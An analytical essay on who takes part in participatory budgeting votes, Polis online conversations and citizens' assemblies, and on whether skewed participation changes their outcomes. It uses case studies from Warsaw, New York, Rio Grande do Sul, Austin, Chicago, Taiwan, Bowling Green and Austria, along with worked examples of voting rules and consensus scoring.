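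The rules help explain this. A Warsaw resident with an idea has to complete an application, collect signatures from other residents, and propose something the city can finish within a calendar year. One participant told McDonough that this work was likely to put people off. Interviewees of every kind said proposals tended to come from highly motivated individuals and groups that were already active. Some local politicians complained that other politicians were using the process to advance small projects and raise their own popularity.

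In Porto Alegre, the share of poor participants similarly shrank between the open meetings and the budget council. But people who propose ideas are not always better off. In a pilot in Sacramento, California, 508 people took part in the idea stage, according to the City of Sacramento's *Participatory Budgeting Pilot Idea Collection Participant Demographics*. Among those who stated their income, 57% had household incomes below $50,000, considerably less than the typical household in the city earns. About a third of participants did not answer the income question, so these data are also incomplete. Participants did skew older, with a median age of 52.

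In New York, 9,586 residents attended workshops in autumn 2024 to suggest ideas, and city staff found 437 of the ideas eligible. The commission then selected 107 people by lot from about 1,500 applicants, balancing them by age, gender, race, ethnicity and education. This group chose the 46 projects that went on the ballots. In Somerville, volunteers scored the ideas and picked the best 20. A small group has a great deal of influence in both cities, since voters can choose only from the ideas it selects. New York's lottery corrects for the group's demographics, but everyone in it had applied, so its members were probably more interested in city government than most residents.

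Warsaw's figures are the only direct comparison here between proposers and voters in the same process. The demands of proposing a project probably produce a similar gap in other cities, but few researchers have measured it. Hänggli Fricker and Pournaras write in *Engagagement in a Participatory Budgeting Process with a Non-Majoritarian Voting Method* that researchers have concentrated on the vote and studied proposals, deliberation and campaigning much less. They surveyed residents of Aarau, Switzerland, before and after a budget vote to see who took part at each stage.

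### Council meetings and elections

Even if its turnout is low and skewed, participatory budgeting might still improve on the other ways residents influence local government. In the United States, the most common of these is speaking at a public meeting. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, studied who speaks at these meetings in 115 California cities, which have about half the state's population.

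Martin and Venugopal collected recordings of more than 25,000 council meetings from 2015 to 2024 and used software to transcribe them and tell the speakers apart. Members of the public almost always have to give their names, so a language model could extract these from the transcripts. The researchers then matched about 70% of the names to voter registration records and used the registered addresses to look up who owned a home. For meetings from 2018 onwards, they compared the speakers with other registered voters in the same cities.

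| | Speakers | Other registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| White, non-Hispanic | 62.3% | 45.9% |
| Women | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| Registered Democrats | 53.7% | 48.2% |
| Homeowners | 74.0% | 70.3% |

About one registered voter in 1,000 speaks at a council meeting in a given year. Even Boston's budget vote reached seven times that share of residents. Most people who spoke at council meetings had also spoken at other meetings, and agendas on land use and zoning drew especially many speakers. When cities ended the remote access they had introduced during the pandemic, fewer people spoke. The age mix of speakers shifted, but there was no other clear change in who spoke.

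The method has an advantage over a voter survey because it does not depend on speakers agreeing to describe themselves. But the software was somewhat less likely to find a match for people with names of African origin, and residents who are not registered to vote, including non-citizens, cannot appear in the data. If these residents rarely speak, the speakers are even less typical of the population than they appear in the table.

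White residents were over-represented by 16 points among speakers at California council meetings and appear to have been under-represented by a similar amount among New York's budget voters. This doesn't prove that budget votes attract a more diverse public than meetings do, because the places differ, New York's commission actively sought out minority voters, and one set of figures comes from official records and the other from an optional survey. A fair test would compare both kinds of participation in one city. Still, New York's results show that white residents are not always over-represented when people take part in local decisions.

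Elections reach far more people than participatory budgeting or meetings do. About 2.2 million of roughly 5.5 million eligible New Yorkers voted for mayor in 2025, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *2025 had highest local voter turnout in 50 years* (2026). That is 40%, and about 16 times the number who voted in The People's Money the following spring. Election voters are also unrepresentative, but less so than people who attend meetings. Martin and Venugopal cite census figures in which White people's share of US voters exceeded their share of adult citizens by 4 percentage points in 2020 and 7 in 2022.

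Those comparisons leave out people who can't vote in elections. The People's Money lets non-citizens and children as young as 11 vote. About 18% of respondents to its 2025 survey were aged 11 to 17. If the voters who skipped the survey were of similar ages, roughly 24,000 voters were in that age group.

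## Whether an unrepresentative turnout changes the winning projects

A skewed turnout changes which projects win only if the people who stayed away would have voted differently and the winners' lead is small enough for the missing votes to overturn. If renters rarely vote but want the same playground as homeowners, the playground wins with or without their votes. If renters want something else, the playground could still win if its lead is large enough.

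The lower the turnout, the smaller the lead a losing project would need among non-voters to win if everyone voted. Suppose a playground beats a skate park by 10 percentage points. At 60% turnout, the skate park would need to lead by more than 15 points among non-voters. At 15% turnout, a lead of 1.8 points would be enough, because there are almost six non-voters for every voter.

Research has found that low turnout affects who wins more in some elections than in others. In *Does Online Voting Change the Outcome?*, Mellon, Peixoto and Sjoberg cite a study of US Senate races in the 1990s, which found that full turnout would have changed few winners because most races were not close. They also cite a study of American city elections, which found that minority candidates regularly lost because turnout was low.

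### Rio Grande do Sul in 2014

The largest test in participatory budgeting comes from Rio Grande do Sul, the Brazilian state whose capital is Porto Alegre. In June 2014, 1,315,593 people voted on part of the state budget, or 15.2% of the voting-age population. Each of the state's 28 regions had its own ballot of 10 to 20 projects, and voters could choose up to four. About 19% of voters took part online and the rest at polling places, using identical ballots. The official results covered about 7 million individual choices and reported online and in-person votes separately, so Mellon and colleagues could compare the two groups' choices.

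The researchers ran two exit polls to find out who the voters were. Interviewers at 50 polling places in Porto Alegre questioned 1,924 people, and 95.5% of those they approached agreed. Every online voter saw a survey invitation after voting, and 13.3% accepted. For the comparison, the researchers used the 4,947 online respondents who appeared to be in Porto Alegre.

Online voters were more often male, under 30 and university-educated. With other characteristics held constant, people with an undergraduate degree were 20 percentage points more likely to vote online than people with no formal education, and those with a postgraduate degree were 39 points more likely. Online voters also had higher incomes, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for education and the other characteristics. The two polls had very different response rates, which could have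 created false differences, but an automated phone survey that contacted both groups in the same way found the same pattern.

Despite these differences, the two groups made similar choices. The researchers dropped one region because its project numbers did not match between the online and offline records, which left 440 proposed projects. For each project they compared its share of the online votes with its share of the offline votes in the same region. Their regression gives

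online share = 0.86 × offline share + a small amount that depends on the type of project

The small amount is always under 2 percentage points. If two projects of the same type were 10 points apart offline, they would typically be 8.6 points apart online. The offline share alone accounts for 84% of the variation in the online share. The match is close, but projects near the funding cut-off could still swap places.

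The researchers also checked whether the better-off online voters gave less support to projects that mainly help poorer people, such as low-income housing. They classed 44 of the 440 projects this way and found a difference of only 0.14 percentage points, which could easily be chance. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap of about one point, which would be sizeable because the average project received only about 6% of the votes in its region.

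Such different people may have chosen alike partly because most of the projects were public goods, such as hospitals and police equipment, and public meetings had already narrowed the list. Mellon and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that voters knew little about the projects. Both groups favoured projects near the top of the ballot and those with longer descriptions. If they are right, some of the agreement came from the layout of the ballot and might disappear in a vote that people had followed closely.

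The study compares two kinds of voter, not voters with non-voters. In the phone survey, 78% of non-voters had not heard of the vote. The nearest the study comes to people who would normally stay away is the 68.7% of online voters in the exit poll who said they would not have voted without the online option. The phone survey does allow a rough comparison of backgrounds:

| | Non-voters | Voters at polling places | Online voters |
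|---|---|---|---|
| University degree | 17.6% | 13.9% | 25.0% |
| Income above 1,500 reais | 32.7% | 25.4% | 45.5% |
| Use the internet daily | 49.7% | 43.1% | 66.7% |
| Aged 16 to 29 | 32.9% | 24.9% | 28.3% |

Non-voters fell between the two groups of voters in education, income and internet use. If these characteristics decided how people voted, the non-voters would probably have chosen much the same projects. But only about 5% of the people called started the survey, and non-voters may differ from voters in ways it did not measure. For example, much of the effort to bring out voters came from supporters of particular projects, so people with no connection to those supporters may have had other priorities.

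### Changed minds and changed turnout in Austin

Austin's 2020 budget survey covered a more divisive subject, police funding. Among people who responded before 29 May, 43% wanted to cut the police budget and 23% wanted to increase it. Among those who responded in the following week or so, after the murder of George Floyd, 93% wanted to cut it and 3% wanted to increase it. Combining only the early responses produced the same budget the city had proposed, so the police cut in the overall result came from the later responses.

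Either residents had changed their minds or different residents were responding. Gelauff and Goel first adjusted the responses for age to separate these explanations. After the adjustment, the share in favour of a cut rose by 38 points, from 49% to 87%, instead of by 51 points, so the influx of young people explains about a quarter of the swing. Adjusting for race or home ownership also left a large shift. But reweighting cannot show whether the young people who responded in June already held different views from those who responded in early May.

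The 2021 survey was more informative. Its 1,525 respondents had much the same make-up as those of early May 2020, so the two groups should have held similar opinions if the only thing that changed in 2020 was who took part. Instead, 33% wanted a significant cut to the police budget, compared with 12% in early 2020, even though the city had already reduced it. Gelauff and Goel also asked volunteers from the 2021 survey whether their views had changed over the past year or two. Of the 196 who answered, 40% said their ideal police force had become smaller, and 25% said it had become larger.

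This is good evidence that many people changed their minds, but they did not all move in the same direction. In 2021, 41% of respondents wanted to increase the police budget, and only 46% wanted to cut it. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2020, because both the questions and the budget had changed, but they are still far from 93%. Gelauff and Goel think that supporters of substantial cuts turned out at a much higher rate in 2020 than in 2021. Changes in opinion and in turnout probably both contributed, and only repeated surveys of the same residents could show how much each did.

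The researchers also looked for similar swings in 14 participatory budgeting votes. They grouped voters who had made similar choices and tracked each group's share of the total as the votes came in. The shares mostly stayed within the range expected if people had voted in random order, but in Austin they moved far outside it. Sudden swings like Austin's seem unusual. This test would not detect a constant skew, because the same kinds of people would be missing from the first day to the last.

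### The claim about Chicago's 49th ward

Maharjan, Majumdar and Pournaras (2024), in *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?*, write that a biased turnout in Chicago's 49th ward led to low-priority projects that favoured particular demographic groups. They cite *Participatory Budgeting in the United States* (Stewart, Miller and colleagues, 2014), which covers the ward's first three years of participatory budgeting but supports only part of the claim.

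The turnout was low and probably skewed. In 2012, 1,324 people voted in a ward of about 52,000, and 479 of them filled in a survey. Of the respondents, 70% were White, compared with 37% of the ward, and about three-quarters owned their homes, compared with 30%. The office of the alderman, who represents the ward on the city council, disputed the figures because not every voter had answered.

"Low priority" comes from a textbook scheme for ranking public works, which puts roads and street lighting near the top and parks, murals and bike lanes near the bottom. By that scheme, 36% of the ward's money went to low-priority projects. In Chicago's other wards, where the alderman decides, almost all the money went to roads, safety and sidewalks. This comparison shows that residents chose differently from aldermen, but not that the Black, Hispanic and renting residents who didn't vote would have chosen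 differently from those who did.

The projects also did not clearly favour the groups that voted most. Stewart and colleagues found "no clear pattern toward funding less diverse and more affluent areas". The area that received the most money, $643,999, was racially mixed and had a median income below the ward's. Six of the 13 census areas received 82% of the money for projects other than street repairs, but the researchers had no data on where the voters lived.

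Changing the ballot may have affected spending more than changing the voters would have. In the first year, residents voted on individual streets, and 16% of the money went to roads. From the second year, the ballot asked what percentage of the budget should go to street repairs, and the share for roads rose to 57%. The voters' demographics hardly changed between the first and third years. Stewart and colleagues caution that priorities may have shifted, but the jump is large enough that the new question is a likely cause.

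### The greedy rule and equal shares

The rule for turning votes into winners also affects whether a skewed turnout matters. *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (Fairstein, Benadè and Gal, 2023) compares two rules. Almost every city uses the greedy rule, which funds the project with the most votes, then the next, and so on until the money runs out, skipping any project that costs more than what is left. The method of equal shares instead gives each voter control of an equal part of the budget. A project can win only if its supporters have enough money left between them to pay for it. Of the projects that qualify, the rule funds the one that costs least per supporter, charges its supporters, and repeats.

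Suppose a town has €100,000 to spend and 100 voters, of whom 60 live in the north and 40 in the south. The projects are:

- a playground for €40,000, with 60 votes, all from the north
- a cycle path for €40,000, with 54 votes, all from the north
- a library repair for €30,000, with 40 votes, all from the south

The greedy rule funds the playground and the cycle path, which leaves €20,000, too little for the library. The south gets nothing, although it has 40% of the voters.

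Under equal shares, each voter controls €1,000. The playground costs €667 per supporter, the least of the three, so it wins first. Its supporters have €333 left each, and the 54 who also want the cycle path can raise only €18,000 for it. The 40 southern voters can pay for the library at €750 each, so it wins too. The remaining €30,000 is not enough for the cycle path. Organisers need an extra step to spend such leftovers.

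If some people don't vote, the budget remains €100,000, so each remaining voter controls a larger share of it. The table shows the outcome at different turnouts, assuming nine in ten northern voters always support the cycle path.

| Who votes | Greedy rule funds | Equal shares funds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone: 60 north, 40 south | Playground, cycle path | Playground, library |
| Half of each area: 30 north, 20 south | Playground, cycle path | Playground, library |
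| Most of the south stays away: 60 north, 10 south | Playground, cycle path | Playground, cycle path |
| Half of the north stays away: 30 north, 40 south | Library, playground | Library, playground |

The choice of rule can make a large difference in real votes too. Maharjan and colleagues report that in Aarau, Switzerland, equal shares funded 17 of 35 projects, though not the third most popular, whereas the greedy rule would have funded 7. They also recalculated 345 past elections and found that equal shares tended to move money from public space, transport and greenery to education, culture and welfare, even though the same people had voted.

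### Random abstention and skewed abstention

Fairstein and colleagues tested how well each rule works when most people don't vote. They recruited just over 1,800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked each to vote in one of four elections in an imaginary city. Each election offered 10 or 20 projects taken from real budget votes. Each participant used one of six ballot formats, such as approving a fixed number of projects or dividing 100 points among them. Each combination of election and format had about 75 participants, of whom 58 on average passed a check for careless voting.

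To imitate low turnout, the researchers picked 40 of these voters at random, worked out the winners, and repeated this 200 times. They also tried samples of 30, 20 and 10. They measured how much the winners varied with a quantity called entropy. For a project that wins in a fraction q of the repetitions, it is

entropy = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Entropy is 0 for a project that always wins or always loses, about 0.47 for one that wins nine times in ten, and 1 for one that wins half the time. The researchers averaged the entropy over all the projects in an election.

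Equal shares was much more stable than the greedy rule. With only 25% to 50% of the voters, it nearly always funded the same projects. The main exception came with "knapsack" ballots, on which each voter picks a set of projects that fits within the total budget. With these ballots, the greedy rule was about as stable as equal shares in two of the four elections.

These results are weaker evidence about a city-wide vote than they might seem, partly because the groups were so small. When opinion on a project is evenly split, the support measured in a random sample of 40 people is typically off by about 8 percentage points, ten times the error of a sample of 4,000. If thousands of people vote and the rest stay away at random, the winners should rarely change under either rule, unless some projects are almost tied. The stability of equal shares is therefore most useful in very small votes.

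The more serious limitation is that people do not stay away at random. Skewed abstention changes each project's share of the vote, while random abstention leaves it roughly the same, so a rule that copes well with random abstention may not cope with a skew. In the example, equal shares funds the library when half of each area stays home, but not when three-quarters of the south does. It gives each group money in proportion to the number who vote, so people who stay home lose their part of the budget to those who vote. Fairstein and colleagues acknowledge that real participation is unlikely to be uniform.

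In Chicago's 49th ward, some people stayed away because they expected to get nothing. La Follette School's *Chicago’s participatory budgeting a positive, but incomplete, step toward inclusion* describes fieldwork there by a researcher named Garcia, who found that some residents doubted the city would complete the projects or distribute the money fairly. Black and Latino residents were more likely to have these doubts. One Black woman told her, "It's not going to be for this part of the neighborhood." If people who think this way do not vote, projects in their part of the ward lose a larger share of their supporters than projects elsewhere and are less likely to be funded under either rule.

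A more realistic test would remove ballots by neighbourhood or age group instead of at random, and see how large the skew has to be before the winners change. That test would still use only the ballots of people who voted, so some researchers have tried using AI models to stand in for those who did not.

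## Who takes part in Polis conversations

People self-select at three points in a Polis conversation. They decide whether to join, whether to write statements, and how many of other people's statements to vote on.

Most participants vote without writing a statement. In Taiwan's 2015 conversation about Uber, Small and colleagues report that about 100 of the nearly 2,000 participants wrote one. In a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, 403 of 2,026 did, according to the Bowling Green Daily News article *Civic Assembly reveals consensus on many issues*. Everyone else voted only on statements this minority wrote, plus any the organisers added.

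Some people also vote far more than others. Participants in Bowling Green voted on an average of 111 statements each. That average could arise if one person in five voted on 500 statements and the rest voted on about 14, and the most active fifth would then have cast 90% of the votes.

### From votes to opinion groups

Polis stores the votes in a table with one row for each participant and one column for each statement. Agreeing counts as 1, disagreeing as −1 and passing as 0. Most of the table is usually empty, because few people vote on everything. The software fills each gap with the average of the votes cast on that statement. If 60 people agreed with a statement, 20 disagreed and 20 passed, everyone who didn't vote on it gets 0.4.

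This makes people who vote only a little look like average participants. The seven-vote minimum removes the most extreme cases. For the rest, the software moves each person away from the centre of its opinion map, multiplying their distance by

√(number of statements / number this person voted on)

Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements therefore ends up twice as far from the center. Small and colleagues call their handling of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc" because it assumes that a person's first few votes indicate how they would have voted on the other statements.

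The software draws the map using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which participants' votes vary most. It keeps the top two. In the Uber conversation, the first direction separated supporters of Uber from opponents and accounted for 22% of the variation. The second mostly reflected attitudes to regulation and accounted for 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70% of the variation.

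The software then sorts people who are close together on the map into groups. It tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that separates people most clearly. It always finds at least two groups, even if participants agree on nearly everything.

Finally, it estimates how far each group agrees with each statement:

group's agreement = (1 + members who agreed) / (2 + members who voted on it)

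Adding 1 to a group's agree votes and 2 to its total votes pulls the agreement rate of very small groups towards 50%. If three people vote and all agree, their rate is 0.8 instead of 1. The group-informed consensus score is the product of all the groups' rates, so strong disagreement in one group is enough to make it low.

### When a group is small or missing

Suppose 900 people in group A and 100 in group B vote on two statements. The first has 80% support in A and 30% in B, and the second has 65% in each. Overall, the first statement has more support, at 75% to 65%. But the consensus score multiplies the two groups' levels of support, which gives about 0.24 for the first statement and 0.42 for the second. Polis would therefore list the second as the better example of common ground.

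| Who takes part | First statement | Second statement |
|---|---|---|
| 900 from A, 100 from B | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 900 from A, 20 from B | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 900 from A, nobody from B | 0.64 | 0.42 |

If B shrinks to 20 people with the same opinions, the scores hardly change. If nobody from B takes part, the software still has to divide the remaining 900 people into at least two groups. If it forms two groups and each agrees at A's overall rate, the first statement's score rises to 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, which is higher than the second statement's score.

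Almost the same thing happens if the 20 take part but the software does not put them in their own group. This could easily happen, because 20 people out of 920 contribute little to the variation that determines the map. If the software groups them with A's members, the first statement's score falls only to 0.62. The score therefore stops a large group from outvoting a small one only if the small group takes part and the software identifies it as a group.

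The score also depends on who takes part within each group. If only B's more moderate members join, and 60% of them agree with the first statement, that statement's score doubles to 0.48 even though opinion in the town has not changed.

### Uber in Taiwan

The organisers of the Uber conversation tried to include the main sides. They invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and bought Facebook advertisements to attract men and women from different parts of the country. This was a sensible way to reduce the risk of missing a whole group.

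In *Sorting a Public*, Moats and Tseng count 1,737 participants, somewhat fewer than Small and colleagues do. These participants cast 47,539 votes, or about 27 each. The software dropped people with fewer than seven votes, which left 1,238 participants. Moderators removed statements they considered unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, which left 98 of nearly 200, so which half of the statements counted depended on their judgment.

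Small and colleagues give no breakdown of participants by age, income or education, but a moderator added statements such as "I am a Taxi driver", which people could agree with to show their connection to the issue. These answers could show whether taxi drivers took part, but not whether those who did were typical of taxi drivers.

The facilitators stopped recruiting once they had at least as many participants as a typical opinion poll. But the large vaccination surveys had far more respondents and were still badly wrong.

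Moats and Tseng reconstructed the conversation day by day. The software found four groups on the first day of voting, three on the second and two on the third. On the third day, more participants seemed to favour regulating or suspending Uber, but by the end, about a month later, the pro-Uber group appeared to be larger. One early statement, which urged the government to suspend Uber without consulting citizens, was popular with one group on the second day but finished with more "disagree" votes than any other statement. This may be partly because early statements have longer to collect votes of every kind. Still, an organiser who had closed the conversation after three days would probably have reported a different balance of opinion.

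### Bowling Green in 2018 and 2025

The 2018 conversation took place on the local newspaper's website. Its 2,026 participants were about 3% of the city's 65,000 residents. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, describes this as a very high rate in *Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization*. Recruiting through a newspaper probably favoured people who already followed local affairs. The American Assembly, the research organisation that ran the project with the newspaper, gives no demographic breakdown in its summary.

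In 2025, Warren County, which includes Bowling Green, used Polis again to ask what people wanted from the next 25 years. Anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county could take part, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*. More than 7,700 people did. They cast 1,034,868 votes, according to WNKY's *What Could BG Be*, an average of roughly 130 each.

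All of Warren County's roughly 140,000 residents could take part, so this turnout was about 5.5% at most, and lower if some participants only worked or spent time there. That is high for an open call, and higher than in 2018. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* equates the turnout to one in ten Bowling Green residents, and an essay by Lukensmeyer (2026) likewise credits the city with engaging 10% of its population. Those figures match the population of the city alone, which the City of Bowling Green's *2026 Calendar ● 2025 Annual Report* gives as over 75,000.

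The National Civic League's *2026 All-America City Finalist* credits more than 100 community partners with helping to reach "communities of all backgrounds" and people who had never had a realistic way to join planning discussions. The partners may well have made a difference, since public hearings had attracted the same small group. Testing the claim would require comparing participants with the county's residents by age, income, race and where they live, because a large number of participants cannot confirm it.

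People who joined at different times also saw different statements. In *BG 2050*, more than 4,700 people had taken part and submitted about 5,500 statements by 9 March, about eight days before the end, according to Horowitz (2025). Nearly 3,000 more people joined after that. Early participants could not vote on later statements unless they came back, so two statements with the same approval rate may have had quite different voters. The final report lists 3,940 unique ideas, so the organisers probably merged or rejected more than a quarter of the statements.

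### Austria's climate council

In 2022, Austria's citizens' assembly on climate policy, the Klimarat, used Polis to get the wider public's reactions to its draft ideas. Paice and Rausch, who helped to organise the exercise, describe it in *Creating an online conversation between a nation and a mini-public*. The exercise consisted of five separate conversations, each starting with statements from the assembly's members. The country's largest tabloid put it on its front page, and news of it also spread through mayors' networks, national radio and a climate campaigner's contacts.

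Between 5,000 and 6,000 people took part, about 0.06% of Austria's population. Many joined more than one conversation. The table shows how many people voted on each topic and how active they were. The share who wrote statements is based on the number of authors, calculated as the number of new statements divided by the average number per author.

| Topic | Voters | Votes per voter | Wrote a statement | Placed in an opinion group |
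|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and land use | 3,617 | 73 | 17% | 82% |
| Mobility | 3,142 | 95 | 29% | 85% |
| Energy | 1,756 | 74 | 28% | 82% |
| Housing | 1,504 | 53 | 21% | 84% |
| Production and consumption | 1,118 | 55 | 21% | 81% |

On each topic, 15% to 20% of voters were in neither opinion group, presumably because they had cast fewer than seven votes. Some people complained that after hours of voting the site still showed more than 100 statements to go. Voters on mobility cast an average of 95 votes, which suggests that others were willing to vote on many statements.

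The organisers collected no demographic data. Leonore Gewessler, the climate minister, told parliament that the survey was completely anonymous and that anyone with internet access could take part (Gewessler 2022). The only evidence of who took part is the website's traffic data. About 3,500 of the site's 6,267 recorded users, or 56%, were in Vienna, which has a little over a fifth of Austria's population. Traffic data locate people only roughly and include visitors who never voted, but these errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

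Participants' opinions were probably skewed too. In every conversation, the larger of the two groups favoured stronger climate measures. In the housing conversation, that group had 904 members and the more sceptical group had 357. Paice and Rausch think that people who wanted climate action were more interested in taking part, and they warn against using the groups' sizes to estimate how Austrians as a whole are divided. Members of the assembly raised the same doubt, and many made little use of the results, although they also had very little time to read them. In an official evaluation that Paice and Rausch quote, the members interviewed praised the idea of involving the public but were uniformly critical of how it had worked.

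### Polis with invited participants

Organisers can also run Polis with people they have selected. The Klimarat recruited its own members from a random sample of the national residents' register, as Statistics Austria's *Anhang Methodenbericht Auswahlverfahren Klimarat* describes. If it had sent its Polis link to a second random sample, it could have compared the answers with those from the open call.

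At a 2023 meeting, Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, contrasted open processes, in which people select themselves, with random selection (Ministry of Digital Affairs, *Conversation with Yasmin Green and Örkesh Dölet*). Tang also mentioned a recent exercise in which about 1,000 Americans had used Polis to help write principles for the AI company Anthropic. Taiwan's conversation about Airbnb was open to everyone, and Airbnb emailed its members in Taiwan to ask them to take part and support the company.

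In 2024, Taiwan's government invited randomly chosen people by text message. When only randomly invited people can join, a company cannot fill a conversation with its customers. But invitees still choose whether to accept, so random invitations work best when the organiser also records who accepts and balances the final group.

The Bowling Green project led to a national one called We the People, run by Google's Jigsaw unit and the Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation. PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide* reports that the organisers randomly selected about 2,500 people across all congressional districts and balanced the group by gender, age, race, party and education. The group is only about a third the size of the one in Warren County, but it is probably a better guide to national opinion than a much larger group recruited by open call would be.

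### Mapping opinions and counting supporters

Supporters of open calls argue that Polis does not need a representative sample, because its purpose is to show the range of opinions and where they overlap, rather than how popular each one is. Paice and Rausch make this argument about Austria, writing that the groups indicate real divisions in society whatever their exact proportions. Tang used the same argument to explain why Airbnb's email did little harm. If a company brings in more people who all vote the same way, their group gains members but does not cover more of the map, and a statement still needs support from the other groups to get a high consensus score.

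It takes far fewer people to discover that an opinion exists than to measure how common it is. In the housing conversation, 72% of the 357 sceptics opposed compulsory replacement of old heating systems, while 64% of the larger group favoured it. Those 357 people were enough to show the Klimarat that the measure would meet resistance, and the assembly could act on that without knowing how many Austrians held each view.

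But even a map of the range of opinions can leave some out. Suppose 5,000 of a city's 100,000 residents share a view, and 3,000 people join a conversation. If residents with this view join at a rate of 0.3%, only 15 take part, making up half a percent of the participants. The software forms at most five groups, so these 15 are unlikely to be one of them, and perhaps none of them will write a statement expressing their view. Tang's argument about numbers is also only partly right, because the software draws the map from everyone's votes, so a large bloc can change which disagreements appear on it.

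Organisers and officials often describe the results as if they measured popularity. The American Assembly calls a successful Polis survey "a statistical portrait of the concerns and priorities of a community". The Computational Democracy Project says Bowling Green's residents gained an understanding of their "collective will". After the 2025 conversation, Doug Gorman, the head of the county government, told the Bowling Green Daily News (*What Could BG Be*) that he saw "a lot of consensus" and that redeveloping the riverfront had over 80% positive feedback.

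The riverfront figure covers only the people who voted on the idea. Even if all 7,700 participants voted on it and lived in the county, a majority of residents would support it only if about 48% of those who didn't take part also supported it, and the Polis votes don't measure those residents' views.

The number of statements that most participants agree with is also a weak measure of how much a community agrees, because it depends on what people choose to write. Paice and Rausch point out that statements with broad agreement far outnumbered divisive ones in Austria, and conclude that societies have more in common than political debate suggests. That may be true, but one of the Austrian points of agreement was that food waste should be greatly reduced, and ten people could write ten versions of it, each adding to the count.

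The software can add to this impression by showing popular statements more often. In the method Small and colleagues describe, the chance of seeing a statement rises with the square of its agreement rate. A statement with 80% agreement is four times as likely to appear next as one with 40%, other things being equal. A conversation can therefore collect a large majority of "agree" votes even if only half its statements are popular.

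According to Paice and Rausch, Polis's founders say it is meant to inform discussion, not to make decisions. Warren County used it partly in this way. Its *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) says that an AI tool summarised the contributions under 12 topics, while working groups in eight policy areas met to develop recommendations. To support a claim about most residents, the county could put the highest-scoring statements to a random sample of several hundred people and report how many responded.

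## Who accepts an invitation to a citizens' assembly, and how panels are balanced

Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues report in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) that usually only 2% to 5% of people invited to a citizens' assembly volunteer. Sortition means choosing people for public roles by lot. When organisers select a panel from these volunteers, they can match the population closely on characteristics they ask about, such as age and education, but they have much less control over other characteristics.

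### Acceptance rates

Some published acceptance rates are far higher than 5%. Jacquet (2017), in *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*, collected figures for citizens' assemblies and similar events with randomly invited members:

| Event | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| AmericaSpeaks and CaliforniaSpeaks | 1% |
| Three Belgian events, 2011 to 2015 | About 3% |
| Ontario Citizens' Assembly | 5.7% |
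| Dutch assembly on electoral reform | 6.2% |
| British Columbia Citizens' Assembly | 7.4% |
| British citizens' juries | Usually about 20% |
| Deliberative polls | About 20% |
| Eleven local citizens' juries in Spain | 29.7% on average |
| Australian Citizens' Parliament | 30% |

Jacquet warns that organisers calculated these rates in very different ways. The choice of denominator alone can double a rate. Climate Assembly UK, a national assembly in 2020, wrote to 30,000 households containing about 60,000 eligible people, and 1,715 volunteered, which is 2.9% of the people but 5.7% of the households. The rate also depends on whether organisers count people who express interest, confirm, or turn up. The G1000, a one-day Belgian event in 2011, planned for 1,000 participants, and 704 came.

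The events also asked for different amounts of time, and some recruiters telephoned people while others wrote to them. Neither difference seems to have mattered much in Belgium. About 3% of people accepted when the G1000 phoned them repeatedly to invite them for a single day, and 3% accepted when a provincial government invited them by letter for three weekends. But three events are too few to show that the time commitment and the method of contact never matter.

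Even at a 30% acceptance rate, most of the people invited do not volunteer. Like turnout in a vote, the acceptance rate does not measure how unrepresentative the volunteers are.

### Who receives a letter

Organisers need a list to invite people at random. The UK and the United States have no population register, so organisers there write to random addresses. Gölz, Maly and colleagues (2025), in *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*, note that postal lists under-represent rural areas, Hispanic households and non-English-speaking households, among others.

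In Germany, each municipality keeps its own register of residents, so organisers have to ask each one for access. The organisers of a national assembly on nutrition wanted to send 20,000 letters, contact no more than 80 municipalities, and give every resident the same chance of an invitation. Opinion surveys meet these requirements by picking larger municipalities more often and contacting the same number of people in each, which here would be 250. But some villages have fewer than 250 residents, and many municipalities are reluctant to let organisers contact more than about 10% of theirs. A survey that reaches too few people in a village can give their answers extra weight, but an assembly can't do the same because each member fills only one seat.

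Gölz and colleagues give every resident the same chance of getting a letter by adjusting how often the lottery picks each place. Germany has about 84 million residents, so 20,000 letters give each a chance of about 1 in 4,200. A town of 5,000 should therefore get 1.2 letters on average. If it receives 250 letters each time the lottery picks it, the lottery should pick it about once in 210 draws, or about once in 84 if it allows only 100 letters.

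The calculation is harder for thousands of places at once because the letters must total 20,000 in every draw. The researchers tested three methods on data from the nutrition assembly, and all three worked within the limit of 80 municipalities. They plan to use one in future German assemblies. It would make the invitations fairer but would not change who accepts them.

### Why people decline

Jacquet interviewed 34 people who had declined an invitation to one of three Belgian events: the G1000, the G100 (a weekend meeting in one municipality) and the Climate Citizens Parliament (three weekends in the province of Luxembourg). He found six reasons for declining, and some people gave more than one.

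| Reason | Example from the interviews | How often it came up |
|---|---|---|
| Family, rest or work came first | A mother of three kept weekends for her family | More than ten times |
| Something else was on that day | A wedding, a birthday, a relative in hospital | More than ten times |
| The event would change nothing | A businessman saw no means of influencing anyone | More than ten times |
| They felt unqualified | A construction worker would discuss a new roundabout but not social security | Less than ten times |
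| They disliked group discussions | A retired man remembered people mocking him at a local meeting | Less than ten times |
| They distrusted politics | A man thought politicians only pretended to listen | Less than ten times |

These reasons affect a panel differently. A wedding on the same day has little to do with a person's opinions, so it reduces the number of volunteers without skewing them much. If young parents decline because they want time with their children, the volunteers will be too old on average, but organisers can correct for age. People who distrust politicians or feel unqualified are harder to replace, because organisers rarely measure either attitude. A panel could match the public in age, sex and education and still be more trusting and confident. Jacquet cites earlier studies that found participants were more interested in politics than the public and felt more able to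 influence it.

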